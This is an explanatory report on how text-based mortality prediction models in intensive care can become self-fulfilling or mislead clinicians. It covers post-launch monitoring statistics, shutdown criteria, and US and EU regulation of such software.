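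A mortality model trained on deaths that followed treatment withdrawal learns clinicians' past decisions as well as the course of the illness, even if its input contains no text about treatment limits. Cheng, Ye and Wei (2026), in *Development and external validation of an interpretable machine learning model*, used first-day structured data to predict in-hospital death among Boston patients with acute brain injury or illness, then tested the unchanged model on eICU patients from other hospitals. Neither database recorded treatment withdrawal consistently enough to separate those deaths from the rest. External validation cannot remove this bias, because the model will also seem accurate at hospitals that withdraw treatment from the same kinds of patients. About 70 per cent of the eICU patients it flagged as high-risk survived, and Cheng and colleagues say it should not be the sole basis for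 limiting treatment.

### A harmful model with a good AUROC

Withdrawing treatment can also improve the model's ranking of patients. Suppose the hospital in the first example has 100 other patients with a 20 per cent risk of death, and their treatment does not change. The AUROC, counting ties as half, is 0.75 if everyone receives full treatment and 0.83 if staff withdraw treatment from half of the high-risk group.

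van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, worked out when this happens in general. They assume that a hospital used to treat everyone or no one, and then starts to choose patients by predicted risk. They call a model self-fulfilling if its AUROC stays the same or rises after the change, and harmful if any group of patients does worse than before.

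One example is radiotherapy to relieve symptoms in advanced cancer. A hospital wants to spare patients the side effects, so it treats only the patients a model expects to live longest, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy. The patients who would have benefited go untreated and die sooner. This widens the survival gap between the two groups, so the model still ranks patients well.

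A change in AUROC can therefore be good or bad news, depending on what the hospital did before:

| Old practice | New practice | If the AUROC rises | If the AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | Treat only low-risk patients | Harm | Benefit |
| Treat no one | Treat only high-risk patients | Harm | Benefit |
| Treat everyone | Treat only high-risk patients | Benefit | Harm |
| Treat no one | Treat only low-risk patients | Benefit | Harm |

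Withdrawing life support from patients with a high predicted risk of death corresponds to the first row. In simulations where treatments helped patients on average, some harmful policies raised the AUROC by more than 0.1.

van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that a model which is calibrated both before and after launch has not improved treatment decisions. If it was calibrated before, its prediction for each group of patients equals their death rate under the old treatment. If it is calibrated afterwards, the same prediction equals their death rate under the new treatment. The two rates must be the same, so either the treatment did not change or the change made no difference. A hospital might still find such a model useful for planning beds or informing families. The proof also assumes a simpler world than a real unit, where staff already treat some patients and not others, but it is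 a good reason not to take stable calibration as a sign that a model helps.

### When a useful alert makes the model look worse

An alert that prompts effective treatment can look like a false alarm. Balcarcel and colleagues describe a model that warns of septic shock, a dangerous fall in blood pressure caused by infection. Staff respond with fluids and hydrocortisone, the blood pressure holds, and the warning appears to have been wrong.

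The table compares the first example with a useful alert. For the alert, suppose 100 patients have a 40 per cent risk of shock, which early treatment halves, and another 100 have a 10 per cent risk, which does not change.

| | Pessimistic prediction, staff withdraw treatment | Useful alert, staff treat early |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted risk in the high-risk group | 90% | 40% |
| Observed risk if staff ignore the model | 70% | 40% |
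| Observed risk after staff act on it | 85% | 20% |
| AUROC before and after | 0.75, 0.83 | 0.70, 0.60 |
| Effect on patients | 15 more deaths | 20 fewer cases of shock |

A hospital that judges models only by AUROC and calibration could keep one whose use kills patients and withdraw one that helps them. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* cites a simulation based on 130,000 intensive care admissions in which acting on a model's predictions made them less accurate over time.

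### What recalibration does to the error

Recalibrating the model on the new outcomes can make either error persist. In the first example, it would lower the predicted risk from 90 to 85 per cent, and the hospital would think it had solved the problem, even though the risk with full treatment is 70 per cent. For the useful alert, it would lower the prediction from 40 to 20 per cent. If the alert goes off at 30 per cent, it would no longer go off for these patients, staff would stop treating them early, and 40 of them would develop shock again.

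Retraining a model can worsen the harm. Balcarcel and colleagues give the example of a patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant, whose chance of survival a model predicts to be 9 per cent. The hospital offers ECMO (artificial heart and lung support) only to patients with at least a 10 per cent chance. Patients like this one die without it, and a model retrained on their deaths predicts a 0 per cent chance of survival. Even if ECMO improves in the meantime, no data can show that these patients would now benefit, because they never receive it.

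Leaving out patients whose treatment staff limited does not solve the problem, because staff usually limit treatment for those who seem sickest. Suppose again that 70 of 100 patients would die with full treatment. Staff withdraw treatment from 50 and all of them die, though 5 would have survived with full treatment. Of the other 50, 25 die. The death rate is 75 per cent if everyone is counted and 50 per cent if the first 50 are left out, but a family deciding about treatment would want to know the 70 per cent rate with full treatment.

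Balcarcel and colleagues recommend trials that randomise whole units, and models that predict the outcome under a specified treatment, such as continued life support. Ideally, these models would use data from randomised trials. With ordinary records, researchers have to assume that they have measured everything that influenced the choice of treatment, which is hard to defend when the choice depended on a doctor's impression or a family's wishes.

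### When the score gets into the notes

The predictions of text-based risk models can also influence the notes that the models later use as input. Suppose a model gives a patient a 30 per cent risk of death, and a worried doctor writes "poor prognosis" in the progress note. If the model has learned that this phrase doubles the odds of death, its next prediction is 46 per cent, although the patient's condition has not changed. The doctor takes the rise as a sign of deterioration and writes "worsening". If that word increases the odds by half, the predicted risk reaches 56 per cent. Copying and pasting can then carry both phrases into later notes.

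Ordinary checks for label leakage would miss this, because the notes existed when the model made its prediction. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about clinicians' recorded judgement in general, and recommends tracing where each important input came from. For a text-based model, that tracing should include the model's own earlier scores as a possible source.

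The size of this effect on risk predictions is unknown. The closest evidence is the experiment by Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci, in which a language model sometimes repeated a diagnosis they had planted in the record. A hospital can keep the score in a separate field and leave it out of the model's input, but the notes would still contain wording the score had prompted, such as "prognosis guarded".

Hospitals could measure the effect by adding such a sentence to past notes and running the model again. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* reports a test that removed information instead, using a diagnostic system for Boston emergency patients that took about two seconds per case. Deleting two blood tests for pancreatitis lowered the system's accuracy on that disease by 54 percentage points, while deleting the imaging reports did not change it.

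### Do clinicians notice a wrong prediction?

A wrong prediction harms patients only if someone acts on it. The two most relevant experiments in critical care tested sepsis treatment advice using structured information, not a risk of death predicted from notes.

*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 38 intensive care physicians in a simulated unit in London. Each physician chose doses of fluid and a blood-pressure drug for six simulated patients, before and after seeing advice that they believed came from an AI system. The researchers had written the advice themselves and made it dangerous for two of the patients. The physicians would have stopped 83 per cent of the unsafe recommendations and 29 per cent of the safe ones. The abstract's figure of 92 per cent for unsafe recommendations also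 counts physicians who asked for a senior opinion.

Eye-tracking worked for half of the physicians. Those physicians looked at the AI screen more when its advice was unsafe, but they did not look more at the explanations on it. The unsafe advice was an extreme dose, which an experienced doctor can recognise. A predicted risk of 60 per cent that should be 40 per cent is less obviously wrong.

Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, 2026) studied less obvious errors. They gave 228 American critical care physicians written cases and advice from a model trained on Boston patients. A panel of sepsis experts had rated every possible treatment. Physicians who saw a single recommended treatment chose an optimal one 56.3 per cent of the time, compared with 31.8 per cent if they had always followed the advice. When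 the advice was poor, they often did well by choosing a treatment close to the recommended one. But physicians without advice chose an optimal treatment 47.1 per cent of the time, and the difference could be due to chance. Advice also raised the share of decisions that exactly matched the recommended treatment from 8 to 27 per cent, and the effect was about as strong when the advice was poor as when it was good.

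A persuasive justification may weaken this resistance. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, showed 46 dermatology physicians a language model's answers with citations. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. When they had been right and the model was wrong, they kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought no citation supported the model, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought one did. The physicians judged for themselves whether the citations supported the model, so the study does not prove that the citations caused the difference. It is also uncertain whether fluent wording alone has this effect, as *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no direct test.

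Physicians trained to use AI can still be misled by its errors. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan took a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI advice critically, then diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-4o. Those whose advice contained deliberate errors in three cases scored 73.3 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 per cent for the others.

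Warnings about specific answers seem to help more. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a similar trial with 72 physicians. Half also saw the model's usual accuracy and a traffic-light rating for each answer, based on evaluations by three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial cannot show which of the two additions made the difference.

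In the simulated unit, unsafe advice increased requests for a second opinion from 40 to 57 per cent, so having a senior doctor available is also a safeguard. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* recommends that clinicians assess the patient before they see the AI's output, and practise with AI advice that is deliberately wrong.

Clinicians may also ignore a mortality prediction. In *The Impact of Machine Learning Mortality Risk Prediction on Clinician Prognostic Accuracy*, a randomised study with written cases, seeing the predicted risk changed about 1 per cent of physicians' recommendations on palliative care and on planning future care. If that holds at the bedside, such a model would do little harm or good.

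### Is the risk new, and can hospitals avoid it?

Severity scores carried the same risk long before text-based models. *Medical futility and its challenges* advises doctors to treat these scores as useful but not authoritative when deciding whether to continue treating an individual patient. Clinicians' own prognoses are also fallible and self-fulfilling, and the reviewers' disagreements in the study by Elmer and colleagues did not involve AI. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* argues that a model could be no worse than clinicians in this respect if its developers gave less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions had influenced. Developers would need records of who saw which prediction and how they responded.

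It is also possible that many of these predictions are right. *Improving sepsis care with Artificial Intelligence. What would Illich say?* asks whether some apparent self-fulfilling prophecies are cases in which clinicians correctly recognised that a patient was dying. This is plausible for the third of cases in which every reviewer put the chance of recovery below 1 per cent.

Clinicians disagree, and this protects patients. When one doctor would stop treatment and another would continue, some similar patients keep receiving it, and their survival can expose a mistaken prognosis. If many units use the same model with the same cut-off, that evidence is lost. The model could be as accurate as the average doctor and still do more harm, because nobody would find out where it is wrong.

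Predictions are safest when staff use them only to add care, such as an earlier review by a senior doctor or more frequent checks. In the framework of van Amsterdam and colleagues, a model that directs a treatment to high-risk patients cannot be self-fulfilling if the treatment helps every group, and its AUROC falls. But staff time is limited, so extra checks for one patient can mean fewer for another whose predicted risk is wrongly low.

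*Using Electronic Health Record Mortality Data to Promote Goals-of-Care Discussions* describes a pilot in which doctors saw a model's mortality estimates for seriously ill patients transferred from other hospitals, partly to see whether this prompted conversations about the goals of treatment. Such a conversation adds care, but it can end in a decision to limit treatment, and an overestimated risk could influence that decision.

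*Fever management with or without a temperature control device*, the protocol for a trial of fever treatment after cardiac arrest, requires an outside physician to make the neurological prognosis after at least 72 hours. This physician does not know which treatment the patient received and does not advise on whether to withdraw life support. A unit with a risk model could similarly ask for an independent prognosis from someone who has not seen the model's percentage or any note that mentions it.

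## What should clinicians watch for after launch, and who must check the model?

A nurse or doctor can often recognise a wrong score within minutes, because they have seen the patient and the model has only the record. But nobody at the bedside can notice that predictions are a few percentage points too low across hundreds of patients. That error appears only in the unit's statistics, so a hospital needs staff who question individual scores and someone who compares predictions with outcomes across the unit.

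### Warning signs at the bedside

| What staff notice | Likely cause | Check | Section that explains the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| The score jumps after a comfort-care or resuscitation entry | The model is using a decision, not a new finding | Look up the score from before the entry | Is the model reading the illness or the clinicians' decisions? |
| The score moves without new findings | A phrase such as "prognosis guarded" has entered the notes | Compare the last two notes | How can a prediction harm patients by being acted on? |
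| The score contradicts the monitor | The newest note is hours old, or a sensor has slipped | Examine the patient, then check the time of the newest note | What are text-based risk models in intensive care, and what makes one reliable? |
| The score matches yesterday's copied note | An outdated statement, such as "intubated", is still in the text | Compare the statement with the patient and correct the note | What happens when notes are written differently? |
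| The patient has almost no notes | The model may treat blank space as a sign of survival | Act as if the patient had no score | Is the model reading the illness or the clinicians' decisions? |
| The score is low but a nurse is worried | The worry, or part of the patient's history, is not in the notes | Call for a review, then write the concern down | Are the predictions less reliable for some groups of patients? |
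| Many scores shift on the same day | A new template, AI scribe or model version | Ask the IT team what changed | What happens when notes are written differently? |
| Most patients with a predicted risk of 80% survive | The percentages are too high for this unit | Hide the percentages and test calibration | Can the predicted percentage be believed? |

A jump in predicted risk after an entry about treatment limits matters most when staff talk to the family. Suppose a patient's predicted risk is 35 per cent at 2 p.m., the team records a decision against resuscitation at 3 p.m., and the risk at 4 p.m. is 80 per cent. The decision caused the 45-point rise, so the rise is not evidence that the decision was right. If the team uses a figure at all, it should use the 35 per cent predicted before the decision.

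A wrongly low score is harder to catch than a wrongly high one because it prompts nobody to act. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), a public briefing from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), discusses how automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestion, can lead staff to follow wrong advice or to miss something because no alert went off. The tendency is stronger when staff have little time to consider other information, so bedside checks have to take seconds. The software can help by displaying the time of the newest note in its input and by withholding the score when a patient has too little text.

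When a mistake in a note causes a wrong risk score, dismissing the score leaves the mistake in the record. Sorin and Klang point out that a wrong drug dose can pass into the next medication list, and that orders, billing codes and quality measures may rely on the same note. They want researchers to follow errors after a clinician signs the note and record whether anyone corrected them. A hospital could do this on a small scale by counting how many of 50 staff-reported errors reappear in later notes.

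### What the hospital should track

Every admission produces notes, while deaths take months to accumulate, so a change in the notes can be detected first. Suppose patients have an average of 1,300 words of notes after a day in intensive care, with a standard deviation of 900. With 100 admissions a month, the monthly average would have a standard deviation of about 90 words. If a new template made notes 30 per cent longer, the average would rise by 390 words, more than four times that standard deviation, and the change would be clear within a month.

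Note length alone can mislead, because a longer note may be padding. The hospital should also count how many notes of each type exist when the model runs, how many patients have none, and how much text the model's input limit cuts off. To track vocabulary, it can calculate the share of words that did not appear in the training notes. But a stable vocabulary does not prove the model is still accurate. In the New York study by Rahman and colleagues, the readmission model failed at one hospital whose wording was at least as predictable as that of the others.

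The alert rate also changes quickly. If a model normally flags 21 or 22 of every 100 admissions, that number will vary by about four either way, so a month with 35 flags per 100 needs an explanation. The hospital should look for one in a dated log of every change to the record software, note templates, AI scribe and model version. It can also keep 200 old notes as a fixed test set and run them through the model after every update. An unaltered model should return the same scores, so any difference reveals a change that the supplier did not announce.

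Staff should also record the outputs they overrule. A pilot in Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, shows why, although it involves administrative decisions rather than risk predictions from notes. In the pilot, called WISeR, AI helps to decide whether to approve treatments in advance. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) reports that in Texas the AI approved 62 per cent of requests, and that the share rose to 84 per cent after clinicians reviewed them. The reviewers had therefore reversed 58 per cent of the cases that the AI did not approve. Calculating that figure requires a record of both the AI's decisions and the reviewers' decisions.

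### How long an excess of deaths stays hidden

To find the expected number of deaths, the hospital adds up the predicted risks of all its patients. If 100 patients a month have an average risk of 10 per cent, it expects 10 deaths. The actual number varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about:

√(100 × 0.10 × 0.90) = 3

Suppose the true death rate is 13 per cent, 30 per cent higher than the model predicts. An average month then has 13 deaths, only one standard deviation above the predicted number. Nearly one month in four will have 10 deaths or fewer, and the model will seem to have predicted the right number or too many.

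The table shows what happens over longer periods if the hospital investigates whenever deaths are more than two standard deviations above the expected number.

| Period | Expected deaths | Standard deviation | Average deaths with the excess | Deaths that trigger a review | Chance of a review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 10 | 3.0 | 13 | 17 | 15% |
| 3 months | 30 | 5.2 | 39 | 41 | 39% |
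| 6 months | 60 | 7.3 | 78 | 75 | 66% |
| 1 year | 120 | 10.4 | 156 | 141 | 91% |

Over a year, 156 deaths against 120 expected is an excess of about three and a half standard deviations, which would almost never happen by chance. The ratio of observed to expected deaths is 1.30, with a 95 per cent range of about 1.11 to 1.49. The hospital can be confident that the model underestimates risk, but it can't be sure by how much.

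Waiting a full year is not the only option. A running tally carries small excesses forward from one month to the next:

new tally = old tally + observed deaths − expected deaths − 1.5

The tally never goes below zero. Subtracting 1.5 each month, half the monthly excess that the hospital wants to detect, stops ordinary variation from building up. A reasonable trigger is 12, or four standard deviations. If seven months bring 13, 11, 16, 12, 15, 13 and 14 deaths, the tally goes 1.5, 1, 5.5, 6, 9.5, 11 and 13.5, and triggers a review in the seventh month, although no month reached 17 deaths. On average, the tally detects a 30 per cent excess after about eight months and gives a false alarm less than once in ten years. Reacting to any month with 17 or more deaths would find the excess slightly sooner, after nearly seven months on average, but would give a false alarm about every four years.

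When more patients die than the model predicted, the model may have become less accurate, the patients may be sicker in ways the notes do not describe, or care may have got worse. Comparing the deaths with those expected from a severity score that uses no text, such as SAPS or APACHE, helps to separate these causes. If the ratio of observed to expected deaths rises for both, the problem probably lies with the patients or their care. If it rises only for the text-based model, the notes are the first thing to check.

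The second number also helps when two changes cancel out. If a new AI scribe records more symptoms and raises the predicted risks by 30 per cent while actual deaths also rise by 30 per cent, the model's ratio would stay at 1, and only the severity score would reveal the problem.

Small groups of patients have too few deaths for these statistics to be useful within a year. A group that makes up a tenth of admissions, for example, has only about 12 expected deaths a year. Clinicians can instead read the notes of each patient in the group who died despite a low predicted risk. This review can find causes of error, such as missing histories, but it cannot measure the error.

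### When to recalibrate, retrain or switch off

Recalibration suits a model that still ranks patients well but predicts risks that are too high, or too low, for low-risk and high-risk patients alike. In the example, raising the average predicted risk from 10 to 13 per cent means multiplying everyone's odds by about 1.34. Before recalibrating, the hospital has to check whether staff changed treatment because of the predictions. If they did, recalibration would build the effect of those changes into the model.

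The model needs retraining when its ranking of patients by risk has worsened, or when the notes have changed permanently, for example because the whole unit now uses an AI scribe. The retrained model needs its own local validation and silent trial. Until it is ready, the unit may be able to keep using the old model to rank patients, with the percentages hidden, if the ranking is still accurate on recent patients.

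Staff should switch the model off before investigating some faults, such as notes that stop reaching the software, an unannounced version change, or more alerts than they can answer. They should also switch it off if a wrong score contributed to harm, at least until someone knows whether it could happen again. Any senior clinician on duty should be able to do this without asking a committee. Switching off is only safe if the unit has kept its earlier routine, such as calculating a severity score and reviewing patients at fixed times.

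Turning the model back on should take longer and involve more people than turning it off. A doctor and a nurse from the unit, a statistician and someone who knows the record system would together understand most causes of a fault. The supplier can explain the fault but has an interest in the outcome, so it should not have the deciding vote. The group should agree before launch on what would trigger a shutdown, because after a bad month it is easy to find reasons to wait.

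Hospitals rarely publish decisions to pause or replace a risk model, and none appears to have described withdrawing a text-based one from intensive care. In 2020, the University of Michigan acted on nurses' complaints within weeks and paused its sepsis alerts, before outcome statistics could have been conclusive. UCSD switched from COMPOSER to COMPOSER-LLM more gradually, using the share of dismissed alerts as its main measure.

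### When US law treats the software as a medical device

Under a 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, decision-support software is not a medical device if it meets four criteria. The current official interpretation, FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), dates from 29 January and replaced a version issued three weeks earlier. In short, the maker must intend the software to:

1. avoid analysing medical images, or signals and patterns such as a heart tracing
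2. display or analyse medical information about a patient, or other medical information
3. support a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment
4. let that professional review the basis of a recommendation, so that they do not rely mainly on the software.

A model that uses only notes can meet the first two criteria, because FDA counts discharge summaries and written radiology reports as medical information. Adding a continuous stream from the bedside monitor would violate the first criterion. Adding vital signs that staff measure from time to time generally would not, but the guidance describes a continuum from single to continuous measurements, and hourly readings in intensive care fall somewhere in the middle.

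The fourth criterion is harder to meet. FDA considers that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions does not meet it, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the software's recommendation. Two examples in the guidance are close to the models that predict death in intensive care. If it meets the other criteria, FDA does not intend to actively regulate software that estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant to help plan the operation with the patient. Software that predicts death in hospital from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate escalation of care, is a device, as is software that predicts a heart attack or similar event within the next 24 hours.

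An hourly warning of deterioration would therefore almost certainly count as a device, whether or not it uses notes. The status of a risk that staff calculate once, to prepare for a conversation with the family, is less clear because it may not be urgent, but a doctor can't easily review how a neural network reached it. The criteria also depend on what the maker intends, so they may not cover a general-purpose chatbot that a clinician asks for a risk, even though its percentages may be worse.

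The FDA already regulates some such predictions. TechTarget reported that an earlier version of the guidance classed software for predicting sepsis and deterioration as a device. Innolitics' *Sepsis ImmunoScore* describes a regulated score that uses up to 22 inputs from the record to sort patients into four levels of sepsis risk. The score is approved only for emergency or hospital patients whose clinician suspects sepsis and has ordered a blood culture, and clinicians must not base a judgement on it alone. A hospital that ran it on every patient would be using it outside its intended group.

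A hospital still has to check for itself whether a predicted risk of 30 per cent is right for the patients of a particular unit, because FDA's rules and guidance do not ensure this. For a device, the maker has to satisfy FDA that the product is safe and effective for its intended use. For software that is not a device, FDA's non-binding guidance recommends a plain-language account of how the maker developed and validated the algorithm.

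### The end of the US model card

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) sets the standards for federal certification of US health record software. From January 2025, a separate rule required certified software that supplied a predictive tool to give users 31 facts about it, including its intended patients, training data, known risks, validation and monitoring plan. The list also covered the tool's validity and fairness in local data, which reflect its performance at the hospital using it. In a letter about the plan to drop the requirement, the California Attorney General's Office (2026) compared the list, often called a model card, to a nutrition label.

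ONC abolished the model card requirement in October 2026 in a final rule known as HTI-5, though it removed only 14 of the 60 certification criteria instead of the 34 it had proposed (ONC, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, 2026). Most of the rule takes effect on 28 December 2026, according to the US Government Accountability Office's *Department of Health and Human Services*, so the requirement has only a few weeks left. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, reports that developers will also no longer face federal certification audits of how they monitor a tool's accuracy over time and reduce its risks.

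ONC's reasons for the change, according to Nonalgorithmic, were that clinicians rarely opened the cards during care, that the cost discouraged investment, and that safety is a matter for FDA and the federal rule against discrimination. A large majority of public comments opposed the change. Some argued that the cards were for the people who buy and oversee hospital software. When a model reads text, this is the stronger argument, because a night nurse has no use for the dates of the training notes, but a hospital committee needs them to judge whether the model was trained on AI-written text. Hospitals will now have to ask for these facts in their contracts, and again with every new version.

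The rule against discrimination requires hospitals with federal funding to make reasonable efforts to identify decision-support tools that use characteristics such as race, sex or age as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination. A text-based model may pick up race from the wording of the notes even when race is not an input, as Adam and colleagues found. A hospital that checks only the list of inputs could miss this risk.

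### European device law and the AI Act

Under the European Union's Medical Device Regulation of 2017, software intended for medical prediction or prognosis is a medical device. The risk class rises with the harm that a wrong decision could cause, so an independent body must normally assess software that informs treatment in intensive care before it is sold. The maker needs clinical evidence for the intended use and must keep collecting performance data after the software is in use. Hospitals that build their own software can avoid part of this process under certain conditions, one of which is that they review how it performs in their own clinical use and correct any faults.

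The AI Act adds requirements for high-risk systems, but later than first planned. The amending regulation, called the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Garrigues. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives two new dates for the main obligations:

- 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services
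- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

The second date normally applies to a text-based risk model that is a medical device. European Parliament documents call the first group "stand-alone" systems, but a risk model can run as a separate program and still count as a regulated product. Emergency patient triage may be an exception. The Act lists it as a high-risk use, so a model that ranks emergency department patients for admission to intensive care could face the earlier date.

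The Act comes closer than the American rules to requiring that a model be accurate where it is used. Makers of high-risk systems must use data that reflect the location and clinical setting where the system is meant to work, as far as its purpose requires. A model trained only on Boston notes would need a good justification for use in a Polish or Portuguese unit. Hospitals that use such a system must follow its instructions, assign trained people to oversee it, and monitor how it runs. If they control the input, they must also make sure it suits the system's purpose, which for a text-based model means checking the notes. If they have reason to think the system endangers patients, they must suspend it and inform the maker and the authorities.

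A hospital that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes over the maker's duties. Retraining a model on local notes could count as a substantial modification, unless the maker planned for it in the original assessment. A hospital should therefore settle in the contract who may recalibrate or retrain the model and who must test it afterwards.
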